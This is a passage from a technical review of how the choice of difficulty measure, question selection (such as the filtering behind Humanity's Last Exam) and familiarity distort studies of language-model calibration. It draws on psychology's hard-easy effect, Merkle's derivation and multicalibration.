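| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (long stories, such as murder mysteries) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Answer length | −0.14 |
| GPQA-Extended (graduate science) | Answer length | −0.17 |
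| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | Answer length | −0.28 |

Longer answers go with harder questions in MATH but with easier ones in MMLU-Pro. One likely reason is that many hard MMLU-Pro questions are calculations with short numerical answers. The MATH figure needs some caution, because a caption in the paper's appendix states that answer length correlates negatively with difficulty throughout. The number of steps tracks difficulty in school word problems but not in competition problems, where one clever step may be harder than ten routine ones. School grade had a weak positive correlation with model difficulty in ARC, a set of school science questions, and almost none in MMLU-Pro.

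Individual questions show how such mismatches arise. One third-grade ARC question in the hardest tenth for models asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Two models with at least 70 billion parameters got it wrong. A high school MMLU-Pro question, also in the hardest tenth, asks how many voters a pollster must survey for a 2.5% margin of error. The usual formula gives 1,536.64, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so a model can do the calculation correctly and still round to the wrong option. A postgraduate question in the easiest tenth asks for a distinctive feature of "high power impulse magnetron sputtering", and only one option mentions short, intense pulses.

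In *RIDE*, Li and colleagues compared their Rasch difficulties for advanced math problems with the problems' existing ratings and found a correlation of 0.34. They also averaged the models' accuracy at each rating level, which should remove most of the noise in single questions, but level and accuracy still correlated at only −0.52. The reported coefficients imply that there were ten levels and that in 11 of the 45 pairs, the models did better on the level rated harder. Some levels may contain only a few problems, which would make their averages unreliable. The ratings follow the Art of Problem Solving scale, but language models probably assigned them, so they are weak evidence about what people find hard.

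Qu and colleagues found better agreement on MATH-500, whose problems have human-assigned levels from 1 to 5. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 140 models. The median estimate generally rose with the human level, with exceptions in geometry and intermediate algebra, and the estimates varied more within the higher levels. They report no correlation coefficient.

### Students' results and models' results

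Grade and answer length may not reflect how people perform either, so a fairer comparison needs questions that many people have answered. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li and colleagues gave 21 models four sets of exam questions with difficulties from real students. The researchers then fitted a Rasch model to the language models' answers:

| Questions | Correlation between student and model difficulty | Solved by over 90% of models: all questions | Solved by over 90% of models: hardest third for students |
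|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam (667) | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading (793) | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing (1,338) | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics (1,385) | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

Many questions that students found hard were easy for nearly every model, but the reverse was rare. In each set, at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models.

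The same models also rated how hard each question would be for students. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with student difficulty and agreed better with one another than with the students' results. The four correlations in the table also average 0.28, so the models' errors match student difficulty about as well as the typical model's ratings do. Li and colleagues conclude that the errors match even less well than the ratings, but this is true only in comparison with the better raters, such as GPT-4.1, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with student difficulty.

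More capable models are not always better raters. GPT-5 averaged only 0.34, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 rated difficulty best on a reading and writing test, while the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate it. In Li and colleagues' study, the models' ratings also barely reflected their own errors. When a model missed one question and got another right, it had rated the missed one as harder only about 56% of the time.

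### Why the correlations are low

Restricting questions to a narrow range of difficulty lowers the correlation between measures. Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems from MATH, while Qu and colleagues used all five levels. If human and model difficulty are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.6 across a full set of questions, the correlation is about 0.33 among the fifth that people find hardest.

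Ceiling effects are another cause of the weak agreement. On three quarters of the medical questions, over 90% of the 21 models answered correctly, so at most two failed. The number of failures on these questions depended mostly on the weakest models. But a ceiling can't fully explain a correlation of 0.13. If these questions were exactly the ones students found easiest, and the remaining quarter had the same order of difficulty for models as for students, the rank correlation would be about 0.75, even with three quarters of the questions tied. The questions that nearly all models solved made up 70% of the third that students found hardest and about 78% of the rest, so the questions that at least three models failed were spread almost evenly across the range of student difficulty.

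Noise in the measures also lowers correlations, and researchers can estimate by how much. Bao and colleagues compared model and human difficulty on two sets of competition problems, HARP and E2H-AMC. They split their eight reference models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways. The median correlation between the two groups' difficulties was 0.46 on HARP and 0.82 on E2H-AMC. By the standard formula for averaging, the reliability of the difficulties from all eight models is about 0.63 on HARP and 0.90 on E2H-AMC. HARP is multiple choice, so lucky guesses may account for its lower figure.

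| | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Measured correlation between model and human difficulty | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Corrected for noise in the models' results | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Also corrected for human difficulties with a reliability of 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The 0.7 is an assumption, and probably too low if many people answered each problem. Even with that assumption, the corrected correlations are well below 1. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used much better human data, from 10,000 solvers of each *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which people form words from a few letters. But the correlations between human difficulty and the models' miss rates were only 0.28 to 0.42.

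The rest of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in what people and models find hard. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, students' solve rates on questions from the US national school assessment had a correlation close to 1 with the success rates that IRT predicts for an average student, so the choice of statistic made almost no difference. The correlations between models and students were much lower. On the best-matching questions, a set of Cambridge reading questions, the probability that models gave to the right answer had a correlation of 0.32 to 0.56 with students' solve rates. On some fourth-grade history questions, the correlation was negative for several models, which means they tended to be more confident in the right answer when students found the question harder.

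*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) suggests how such differences can arise when models mark students' short answers. The questions that human markers disagreed on were not reliably the ones where models agreed poorly with human markers. The paper attributes human disagreement to ambiguity and vague marking rules, and many model failures to children's spelling and the way models split text into pieces.

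A correlation of 0.3 between two measures does not prove that either is wrong. A better test is whether a measure predicts the results of new respondents of the same kind. The difficulty measure from Kordi and colleagues passes that test, because newer models did worse on the harder groups of questions, even though the groups hardly match school grade.

### The same answers sorted in two ways

When two difficulty measures disagree, a model's calibration can worsen with difficulty under one and stay nearly flat under the other. In a hypothetical set of 300 questions with roughly the same mix of difficulty as the medical exam, nearly all models solve 70 of the 100 questions that students find hardest and 156 of the other 200. The tested model averages 95% confidence and 96% accuracy on those 226 questions, and 80% confidence and 55% accuracy on the remaining 74, however hard students find them.

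| Sorted by | Group | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' results | Easy | 226 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Models' results | Hard | 74 | 0.80 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| Students' results | Easier two thirds | 200 | 0.92 | 0.87 | +0.05 |
| Students' results | Hardest third | 100 | 0.91 | 0.84 | +0.07 |

The gap rises by 0.26 when questions are sorted by difficulty for the model, but by only 0.02 when they are sorted by difficulty for students. Model-hard questions make up 30% of the students' hardest third and 22% of the rest, a difference of 8 percentage points, so the second rise is only 0.08 × 0.26, or about 0.02. With this many questions, the standard error of the second rise is about 0.04, so a study that used only students' results would probably report no degradation.

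Both results are correct. The second means that difficulty for students is a poor predictor of the model's overconfidence, but it does not show that the model's confidence is reliable near the limit of its ability. Researchers who have both measures can report the gap for all four combinations, which here would be +0.25 on model-hard questions and −0.01 on model-easy ones, in both student groups. The opposite pattern is also possible. In the previous section's example of errors that all the models shared, sorting by human solve rate showed the larger rise.

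Direct tests of this on real confidence data seem to be rare. Bao and colleagues came close. They measured several signs of uncertainty in each model and compared them with the error rate of the other models:

| Sign of uncertainty | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes when the problem is reworded | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Long solution | 0.57 | 0.49 |
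| Uncertainty about each next token | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Part of each correlation could arise because models are less certain when they are wrong. But among problems a model answered correctly, the correlation for rewording was still 0.42 on HARP and 0.55 on E2H-AMC. Among problems it got wrong, the average correlation fell to about 0.18, so this sign is much less informative on the questions where overconfidence does the most harm.

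These correlations show whether a model becomes less certain as questions get harder for other models, but not whether its confidence falls far enough to match its accuracy. Bao and colleagues also used model difficulty for all these analyses, although both problem sets include measures of difficulty for humans. Computing the calibration gap and sorting the same answers by both difficulty measures would require no new human testing.

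The measures agree on some questions. *GRACE* (2025) uses quiz questions that reveal clues gradually, and both human teams and models became more accurate as they saw more clues. All the models were overconfident early in the questions, when the answer was hard for both people and models.

### The measures side by side

The last column of this table gives the main thing other than difficulty that can change each measure.

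| Measure | Whose difficulty | Needs an answer key? | Can it depend on the scored answers? | Main contaminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solve rate | The people tested | Yes | No | Misleading wording, time limits |
| Expert rating | People, as experts imagine them | No | No | Technical or complicated wording |
| School grade or contest level | People at that stage | No | No | When schools teach the topic |
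| Demand rubric or step count | The task itself | No | No | Unusual or long questions |
| Error rate or IRT difficulty from other models | The models in the pool | Yes | Only if the pool includes the tested model | Familiarity, related models |
| Tested model's own error rate | The tested model | Yes | Yes, unless it comes from separate runs | Luck in the scored answers |
| Disagreement between models | The models in the pool | No | Only if the pool includes the tested model | Errors that models share |
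| Disagreement between one model's samples | That model | No | Yes, if it is the tested model | Errors that the model repeats |
| Length of the reference solution | The task, as its author solved it | Needs a written solution | No | Writing style, answer format |
| Length of a model's reasoning | The model that wrote it | No | Yes, if it comes from the scored answers | Wordiness, failed attempts |
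| Model's difficulty rating | Whoever the prompt names, as the model imagines them | No | Yes, if the tested model gives it | Prompt wording, the rater's own ability |

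## Overconfidence produced by how questions are sorted and selected

A calibration gap can grow with difficulty because of how researchers sorted or chose the questions, even if nothing is wrong with the model's confidence. Psychologists learned this from experiments on people. They described the hard-easy effect in the 1970s and then argued for decades about whether it came from people's thinking or from the design of the experiments.

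### The hard-easy effect in people

A typical experiment asked general knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more people. Participants chose an answer and stated their confidence, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Many psychologists attributed the overconfidence to a mental bias, such as searching memory only for facts that support the chosen answer.

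Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) attributed overconfidence on quizzes to how the questions were selected. People answer such questions with rules of thumb that usually work. Rome is farther north than New York, but someone asked to compare them may choose New York because it has colder winters and colder places tend to be farther north. Quiz writers like surprising facts, so their quizzes contain too many questions on which a good rule fails. If people's confidence matches how often the rule works in the world, they will look overconfident on the quiz. When Gigerenzer and colleagues drew questions at random from a defined set, such as comparisons between large German cities, they found almost no overconfidence.

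Griffin and Tversky (1992) replied that the random city questions were easier. Participants got 72% of them right but only 53% of the quiz questions, so the difference in overconfidence could be another case of the hard-easy effect. Griffin and Tversky's own experiment covered the population, voting rates and education levels of US states. People got 68%, 51% and 49% right on the three topics, and their confidence was higher than their accuracy.

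Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) pointed out that random error in the confidence people state can look like overconfidence. Many of the answers people give at 95% will be ones where the error raised their stated confidence, so fewer than 95% will be right. But if researchers sort the same judgments by how often people were right, average confidence will be less extreme than accuracy, which looks like underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones.

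Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, had enough data to test these explanations against one another. They collected results from 95 groups of participants who had answered questions chosen by experimenters, and 35 groups who had answered randomly drawn ones:

| | Chosen questions | Randomly drawn questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
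| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Calibration gap | +0.09 | +0.01 |

People were equally confident on the chosen and random questions but got fewer of the chosen ones right, as Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted. To answer Griffin and Tversky, Juslin and colleagues also compared hard sets with the same accuracy, about 65%. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.10 on the chosen questions and by 0.05 on the random ones. So the choice of questions affects overconfidence even at equal difficulty, though people were still somewhat overconfident on the hard random sets.

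Juslin and colleagues then asked how much of the hard-easy effect in their own laboratory's data came from two artifacts. Across 17 sets of random questions, the slope of the gap on accuracy was −0.63, so the gap was 0.063 higher for every 10-point drop in accuracy.

The first artifact arises because the confidence scale runs only from 50% to 100%. When people report their confidence, someone who is certain can err only downward, and someone who is guessing can err only upward. Random errors therefore lower average confidence on easy questions and raise it on hard ones. Correcting for this changed the slope to −0.41.

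The second artifact arises because accuracy is used both to measure a set's difficulty and to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy. If participants do badly on a set by chance, the set looks harder and the participants look more overconfident. Juslin and colleagues removed this link by measuring accuracy on one half of each set and the gap on the other half. This correction alone changed the slope to −0.42, and both corrections together brought it to −0.20.

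The last slope is not distinguishable from zero, so the hard-easy effect had almost disappeared. However, with so few sets, the slope's 95% confidence interval is wide (−0.47 to +0.07), and the data are also compatible with an effect three quarters as large as the original. Juslin and colleagues also advise caution, because each correction relies on assumptions and the errors may add up.

Both artifacts can affect language models. Most studies ask models for a confidence between 0 and 100%, and models often answer near the top of that range, where errors can mostly only lower the stated confidence. The second artifact can be calculated exactly.

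### How a perfectly calibrated judge shows the effect

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), derived the condition under which the effect appears. Suppose a judge, either a person or a model, answers several sets of questions. For each set, let d be the accuracy and f the mean confidence, so the calibration gap is f − d. A hard-easy effect means that the gap is larger on sets with lower accuracy, so the covariance between the two is negative. That covariance equals the covariance of confidence with accuracy minus the variance of accuracy, so the effect requires

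cov(f, d) < var(d)

The left side is sd(f) × corr(d, f) × sd(d), and the right side is sd(d) squared. Dividing both by sd(d), which is positive whenever the sets differ in accuracy, shows that the effect appears exactly when

sd(f) × corr(d, f) < sd(d)

The effect appears if mean confidence tends to rise by less than one point for each point that accuracy rises. A bad judge easily meets this condition. Merkle's example is a student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes and whose confidence has nothing to do with the questions. The correlation between confidence and accuracy is then zero, so the slope of the gap on accuracy is −1.

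A perfectly calibrated judge meets the condition too. Suppose a judge has exactly a 75% chance of answering each question correctly and always states 75% confidence. The judge gets 17 of 20 questions right (85%) on one set and 13 of 20 (65%) on another, so confidence minus accuracy is −0.10 on the first set and +0.10 on the second. The second set looks harder, and the judge looks overconfident on it, only because of luck.

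More generally, let t be the judge's true average chance of success on a set, and e the chance error in the observed accuracy, so that d = t + e. A judge who is calibrated on every question has f = t. The gap is then t − (t + e) = −e, and its slope on accuracy is

slope = cov(t + e, −e) / var(t + e) = −var(e) / (var(t) + var(e))

This is negative unless there is no luck. Merkle concludes that researchers can learn nothing from a hard-easy effect about how good a judge is. That is true of its sign, but its size can still be informative, because the part that comes from luck shrinks as sets get larger.

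If p is the chance of success on a single question, the variance of the luck in a set of n questions is the average of p(1 − p) divided by n. In one of Merkle's examples, the chances are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, which makes the average 0.167. Suppose also that the sets' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, so var(t) = 0.01:

| Questions per set | Slope for a perfectly calibrated judge |
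|---|---|
| 20 | −0.45 |
| 30 | −0.36 |
| 100 | −0.14 |
| 1,000 | −0.02 |

Studies that compare competition sets of 30 questions can find a sizable effect even in a perfectly calibrated model, but this artifact is negligible with a thousand questions per group.

Merkle reached a more pessimistic conclusion by assuming that all the sets come from the same pool of questions. The sets then differ in difficulty only because of which questions they happen to contain, and these differences shrink with set size as fast as the chance variation in the answers does. The slope in this example would therefore be −0.89 for sets of any size. Experimenters who deliberately build easy and hard groups avoid this problem, because the difference between the groups stays the same however many questions they add.

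Using large sets of questions helps less if the sets hardly differ in difficulty. If their true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.02, even sets of 1,000 questions give a slope of −0.29. This could happen when someone ranks a dozen similar benchmarks by a model's accuracy and plots the gap against the ranking. Measuring accuracy and the gap on separate halves of each set, as Juslin and colleagues did, would remove the artifact.

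Having many questions also doesn't help if researchers sort each question by the model's own answer to it. Each question is then a set of one, so the luck in its outcome never averages out.

### Sorting by outcomes and sorting by features

Labeling the questions a model missed as hard creates a meaningless difference in overconfidence between hard and easy questions, as in the earlier example of 100 questions answered at 75% confidence. For anyone who gives every answer the same confidence, confidence minus accuracy is exactly 1 higher on the wrong answers than on the right ones. Similarly, a weather forecaster who correctly gives a 70% chance of rain will look overconfident if we count only the days that stayed dry.

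A report that a model was "75% confident even when it was wrong" has the same flaw, though it sounds damning. Comparing the model's confidence on wrong answers with its confidence on right ones is more useful, because it shows whether the model is more confident when it is right.

Now suppose that we sort the questions by a feature that we can see before the model answers. Half the questions are about federal law, and the model has a 90% chance on each. The other half are about the law of one small state, and its chance is 50%. The model gives 70% confidence every time:

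| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| State law | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| All | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Overall, 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right, so calibration is perfect and the ECE is zero. The two gaps are still real failures, and a lawyer who asks only about state law will trust the model too much.

In the second case, somebody could correct the confidence. Changing it to 90% for federal questions and 50% for state ones lowers the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (the *Brier score*) from 0.21 to 0.17. No such rule could help in the first case, because nobody knows which group an answer belongs to until someone has marked it.

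This is why a difficulty measure should not depend on the answers that the study scores. Even the tested model's own accuracy is acceptable if it comes from separate runs. If all 100 questions in the earlier example were equally hard, sorting them by the results of a second run would leave accuracy at about 75% in both groups, and the gaps would disappear.

However, a real gap can arise because the model lacks information. A forecaster without satellite images may be perfectly calibrated overall, but someone who has the images can pick out days that are likely to stay dry, and on those days the forecaster will be overconfident about rain. Similarly, human solve rates may contain information about a question that no one could get from its text. If that information predicts the model's errors, the model will be more overconfident on the hard questions even if it makes the best possible use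 of the information it has. This overconfidence still matters to people who know the solve rates, but it doesn't show that the model reasons badly about its own ability. LifeEval avoids this problem because the model could work out the best possible score from the facts in the question.

### Calibration within groups

Computer scientists have a name for the stricter standard that the legal example fails. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum called it *multicalibration* in a 2018 paper. It starts with a list of groups, which may overlap. For instance, a question can be about state law, be written in Spanish and have a long text. For every group g on the list and every level of confidence v, the share of right answers should be close to v:

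|share right among answers in g with confidence v, minus v| ≤ α

Here α is a small tolerance, and very small groups are usually exempt. A calibration gap of zero in every group is not enough, because overconfidence at one confidence level can cancel underconfidence at another.

Researchers can correct a model's confidence to meet this standard with questions whose answers are known. They check every group at every level of confidence until they find a difference larger than α, adjust the confidence on those answers by that difference, and start again. Each correction reduces the Brier score by the share of answers affected times the square of the difference. In the legal example, lowering confidence on the state questions reduces the score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and raising it on the federal questions reduces the score by another 0.02. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the procedure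 eventually stops.

Applying this to language models requires defining groups of prompts, since prompts don't come with obvious ones. Detommaso, Bertran, Fogliato and Roth (2024) formed groups by clustering prompts with similar meanings and by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The second method could produce difficulty groups, for example by asking whether a question requires several steps of calculation. A demand rubric or a rating from another model would also work, because either can be applied to a question that nobody has answered. Human solve rates can show that a model is miscalibrated within groups, but they can't be used to correct its confidence on questions that no one has tried.

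The more groups researchers check, the more gaps between confidence and accuracy they will find by chance. For groups of 50 answers with 70% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.065, so about one group in twenty will have a gap larger than 0.13 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Researchers should therefore choose the groups in advance or confirm any gap they find on new questions.

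### Benchmarks built from questions that models fail

Many recent benchmarks include a question only if existing models got it wrong. The best known is *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. Each question first went to several leading models, and went on to expert review only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Experts then reviewed these and narrowed them down.

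The organizers asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. They reported an *RMS calibration error*, which resembles ECE but squares the difference in each bin before averaging and takes the square root afterward. The first four rows below are from the original paper. The GPT-5 figures are from the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), and the rest are from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page.

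| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |

The model at the top of the leaderboard in late 2026 has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39.

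Calibration error falls when accuracy rises, even if confidence stays the same, so the table doesn't show directly whether models became more cautious. But it does give bounds on their average confidence. The RMS error is never smaller than the calibration gap, so GPT-5, with an accuracy of 25% and an error of 50, had an average confidence of at most 75%. GPT-4o's error of 89 implies an average difference of at least 0.89² = 0.79 between confidence and accuracy, so its average confidence was 82% or more. GPT-5 was therefore both more accurate and less confident than GPT-4o.

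Phan and colleagues note that the low scores are partly by design. They also conclude that models fail to recognize when questions exceed their abilities. That is a fair description of the results on these questions, but the selection makes it hard to generalize to other expert questions. About 81% of the 70,000 attempts did not pass the filter, mostly because a model did too well on them. A model that answered all 70,000 with 85% confidence and got 75% right would have a gap of +0.10, which is moderate overconfidence. On the 13,000 questions that passed because this model and the others failed, its accuracy would be zero and its gap +0.85. The figures for the earliest models are consistent with either such a model or one that is wildly overconfident on everything.

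In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used a much weaker filter on questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They tried each starting question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. The question also had to be simple and relatable, and a leading model's failure on it had to be shocking. The final test has 544 questions in families of four, with each family built around one starting question.

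A filter like this lets through many questions that models nearly always solve. If all five models each have a 95% chance of answering a question correctly and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 64%. This helps explain why the five best models get 96% to 98% of the final questions right on a single try.

Neither benchmark should serve as a difficulty group alongside ordinary questions. If a study compares unfiltered school exam questions with HLE, whose questions were included only if models failed them, the filter will cause some of the rise in the gap between confidence and accuracy. Conversely, if the easy group consists of questions that people find simple but models have failed, its gap will be too large, which may hide a real decline in calibration on harder questions.

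### Why the filter affects models that were not part of it

A benchmark built from questions that an older model missed can make a newer model look overconfident if the two models tend to make the same errors, even though the newer model had no part in choosing the questions. Suppose the newer model gets 70% of all submitted questions right and always states 70% confidence, so it is calibrated on the full set. If its errors were unrelated to the older model's, it would also get 70% of the benchmark questions right, and its gap (confidence minus accuracy) would be zero. If it shares enough of the older model's errors to get only 50% of them right, its gap on the benchmark is +0.2.

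The bias gets stronger when several models have to fail. Suppose that every model has a 90% chance on 60% of the submitted questions, a 50% chance on another 32%, and no chance on the remaining 8%. Apart from this, their errors are independent. The new model still gives 70% confidence to everything:

| Older models that had to fail | Submissions kept | Share of kept questions that no model can solve | New model's accuracy | Calibration gap |
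|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 17% | 48% | 0.27 | +0.43 |
| 4 | 10% | 80% | 0.10 | +0.60 |

With four older models, the filter makes a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident. But if the new model had given confidences of 90%, 50% and 0% to the three kinds of question, its gap would be zero in every row. The filter creates a gap only if the models share weaknesses that their confidence doesn't reflect. This is the same kind of failure as in the legal example, except that here the filter has picked out the feature, and people may not know what that feature is.

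The filter also concentrates questions whose answer key is wrong, because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 wrong or unphysical reference answers among 99 HLE physics questions.

Models share many weaknesses. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of research problems in materials science, all five general-purpose models solved 105 problems and all five failed another 129, together about 70% of the test. Both outcomes would have been rare if the models had been equally good and their errors independent. Some of this agreement arises only because some problems are harder than others. But on 81 of the 129 unsolved problems, at least three models gave the same wrong answer. A model filter would let all 129 through, and a new model prone to the same wrong answers would probably be confident in them.

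The first results on HLE are consistent with this. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini came out in January 2025, the same month as the benchmark and after the filtering. They answered only 8.5% and 13.4% of the text questions correctly, with calibration errors of 73 and 80. Newer models have less in common with the models used for filtering. On HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions launched in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right. The bias from the original filter should be much weaker for such a model, but new filtering can reintroduce it. Scale Labs reports that HLE-Rolling, an updated version of the test, has replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If "easy" means that current models solve them, this repeats the original selection with newer models.

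Filtered benchmarks are still useful for comparing models. The second-place model on the Scale Labs leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy and a calibration error of 51. The filter can't easily explain such a large difference, so the second-place model's confidence really is much closer to its accuracy on these questions.

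To estimate how overconfident a model is on expert questions in general, researchers also need some of the questions that the filter rejected. In the example with 70,000 submissions, the imagined model got about 92% of the 57,000 rejected questions right, so its gap on them was −0.07. A random sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate that gap fairly precisely. Weighting the two gaps by the number of submissions gives (13 × 0.85 − 57 × 0.07) / 70, which recovers the true gap of +0.10. The sampled questions would need the same expert review as the accepted ones, but this would add only 1,000 questions to the 13,000 that went to reviewers.

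## When familiarity is mistaken for difficulty

Recalling the birthplace of a little-known footballer takes no more reasoning than recalling Lionel Messi's, but models get it wrong more often because the answer appeared rarely or never in their training data. A low solve rate therefore doesn't show whether a question is unfamiliar or takes more work to answer.

Familiarity can mislead a calibration study because it does not always change accuracy and confidence by the same amount:

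| What the model often met in training | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The subject and the fact in question | Higher | Higher |
| The subject, but not the fact | About the same | May be higher |
| The test question with its answer | Higher, however demanding the question | Varies |

A model can be overconfident when asked about an obscure detail of a famous subject. A demanding test question can also look easy because the model has memorized it.

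### The feeling of knowing

Psychologists use the term *feeling of knowing* for the sense that an answer is somewhere in memory even when it does not come to mind. This feeling predicts later recall fairly well, but people infer it from clues, including how familiar the question's words are and how much comes to mind, whether right or wrong. Koriat and Levy-Sadot reported in 2001 that both of these contribute. Someone who has read a lot about Napoleon may feel close to remembering his mother's maiden name without ever having learned it.

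Unfamiliar content doesn't always cause overconfidence. In 1993 Juslin made easier and harder sets of general knowledge questions by choosing more and less familiar content, without changing how often people's rules of thumb gave the right answer. People were well calibrated on both sets, with no hard-easy effect, so their confidence must have fallen about as much as their accuracy. If language models behaved like this, the share of unfamiliar questions in each difficulty group would not affect the calibration gap.

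*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that models judge difficulty from the question alone. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write out solutions to MATH problems and asked it at several points whether it could solve the problem correctly. As it wrote more, the probability of "yes" moved closer, on average, to 1 on some problems and to 0 on the others. The model's judgment therefore depended on what it had written so far as well as on the question, similar to how people rely on whatever comes to mind.

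Fu and colleagues also trained the same model on trivia questions and their answers. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 68% to 87%, but the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.70 to 0.46. This is slightly worse than chance, so the judgments no longer separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Brief training on a narrow set of facts is quite different from seeing them repeatedly in ordinary text, so the result may exaggerate how much accuracy and the quality of the judgments diverge in a finished model.

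### Famous names and confident errors

PopQA, a 2023 set of factual questions, made it common to measure familiarity by how many people view a subject's Wikipedia page. Later studies use this and similar counts to test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether the products that models recommended were in the store's catalog. With Amazon data, 52.1% of a Mistral model's recommendations were in the catalog when the target product was popular, but only 28.2% were when it was obscure. For Claude, the share fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Average confidence hardly changed, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 24 points for Mistral and 10 for Claude.

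Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked more closely at the wrong answers. They asked six models, all now fairly old, for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer, and popularity as the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a name. Depending on the topic, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right one. The median wrong birthplace had 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the median right one. For films, however, the median wrong director was much more obscure than the right one (5 editions against 21), so models do not simply give a famous name when they get an answer wrong.

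Ni and colleagues then tested which kind of popularity goes with confidence in wrong answers, holding the other kinds fixed:

| Kind of popularity | Films | Songs | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the subject and the model's answer appear in the same article | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

The figures are rank correlations, so they don't prove that popularity causes the confidence, and each range covers the models tested. Confidence in wrong answers was only slightly higher when the subject was famous. For films and songs, it was more strongly correlated with how closely the wrong answer was linked to the subject. For example, a model might name a film's producer as its director. So a study that measures only how famous the subject is will miss much of the familiarity that goes with confident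 errors.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, varied popularity directly by changing how famous the wrong options were while keeping each multiple-choice question and its right answer fixed. Across 22 open models, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. Much of this apparent overconfidence comes from the test's design. In some versions, every wrong option is more famous than the right answer, so a model that picks a very famous option is almost bound to be wrong.

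It is fairer to compare a model's accuracy on different versions of the same questions:

| Model | Random wrong options | Famous wrong options | Obscure wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |

Famous wrong options lowered the scores of the two stronger models by 6 to 7 points but did not lower those of the two weaker ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

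### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

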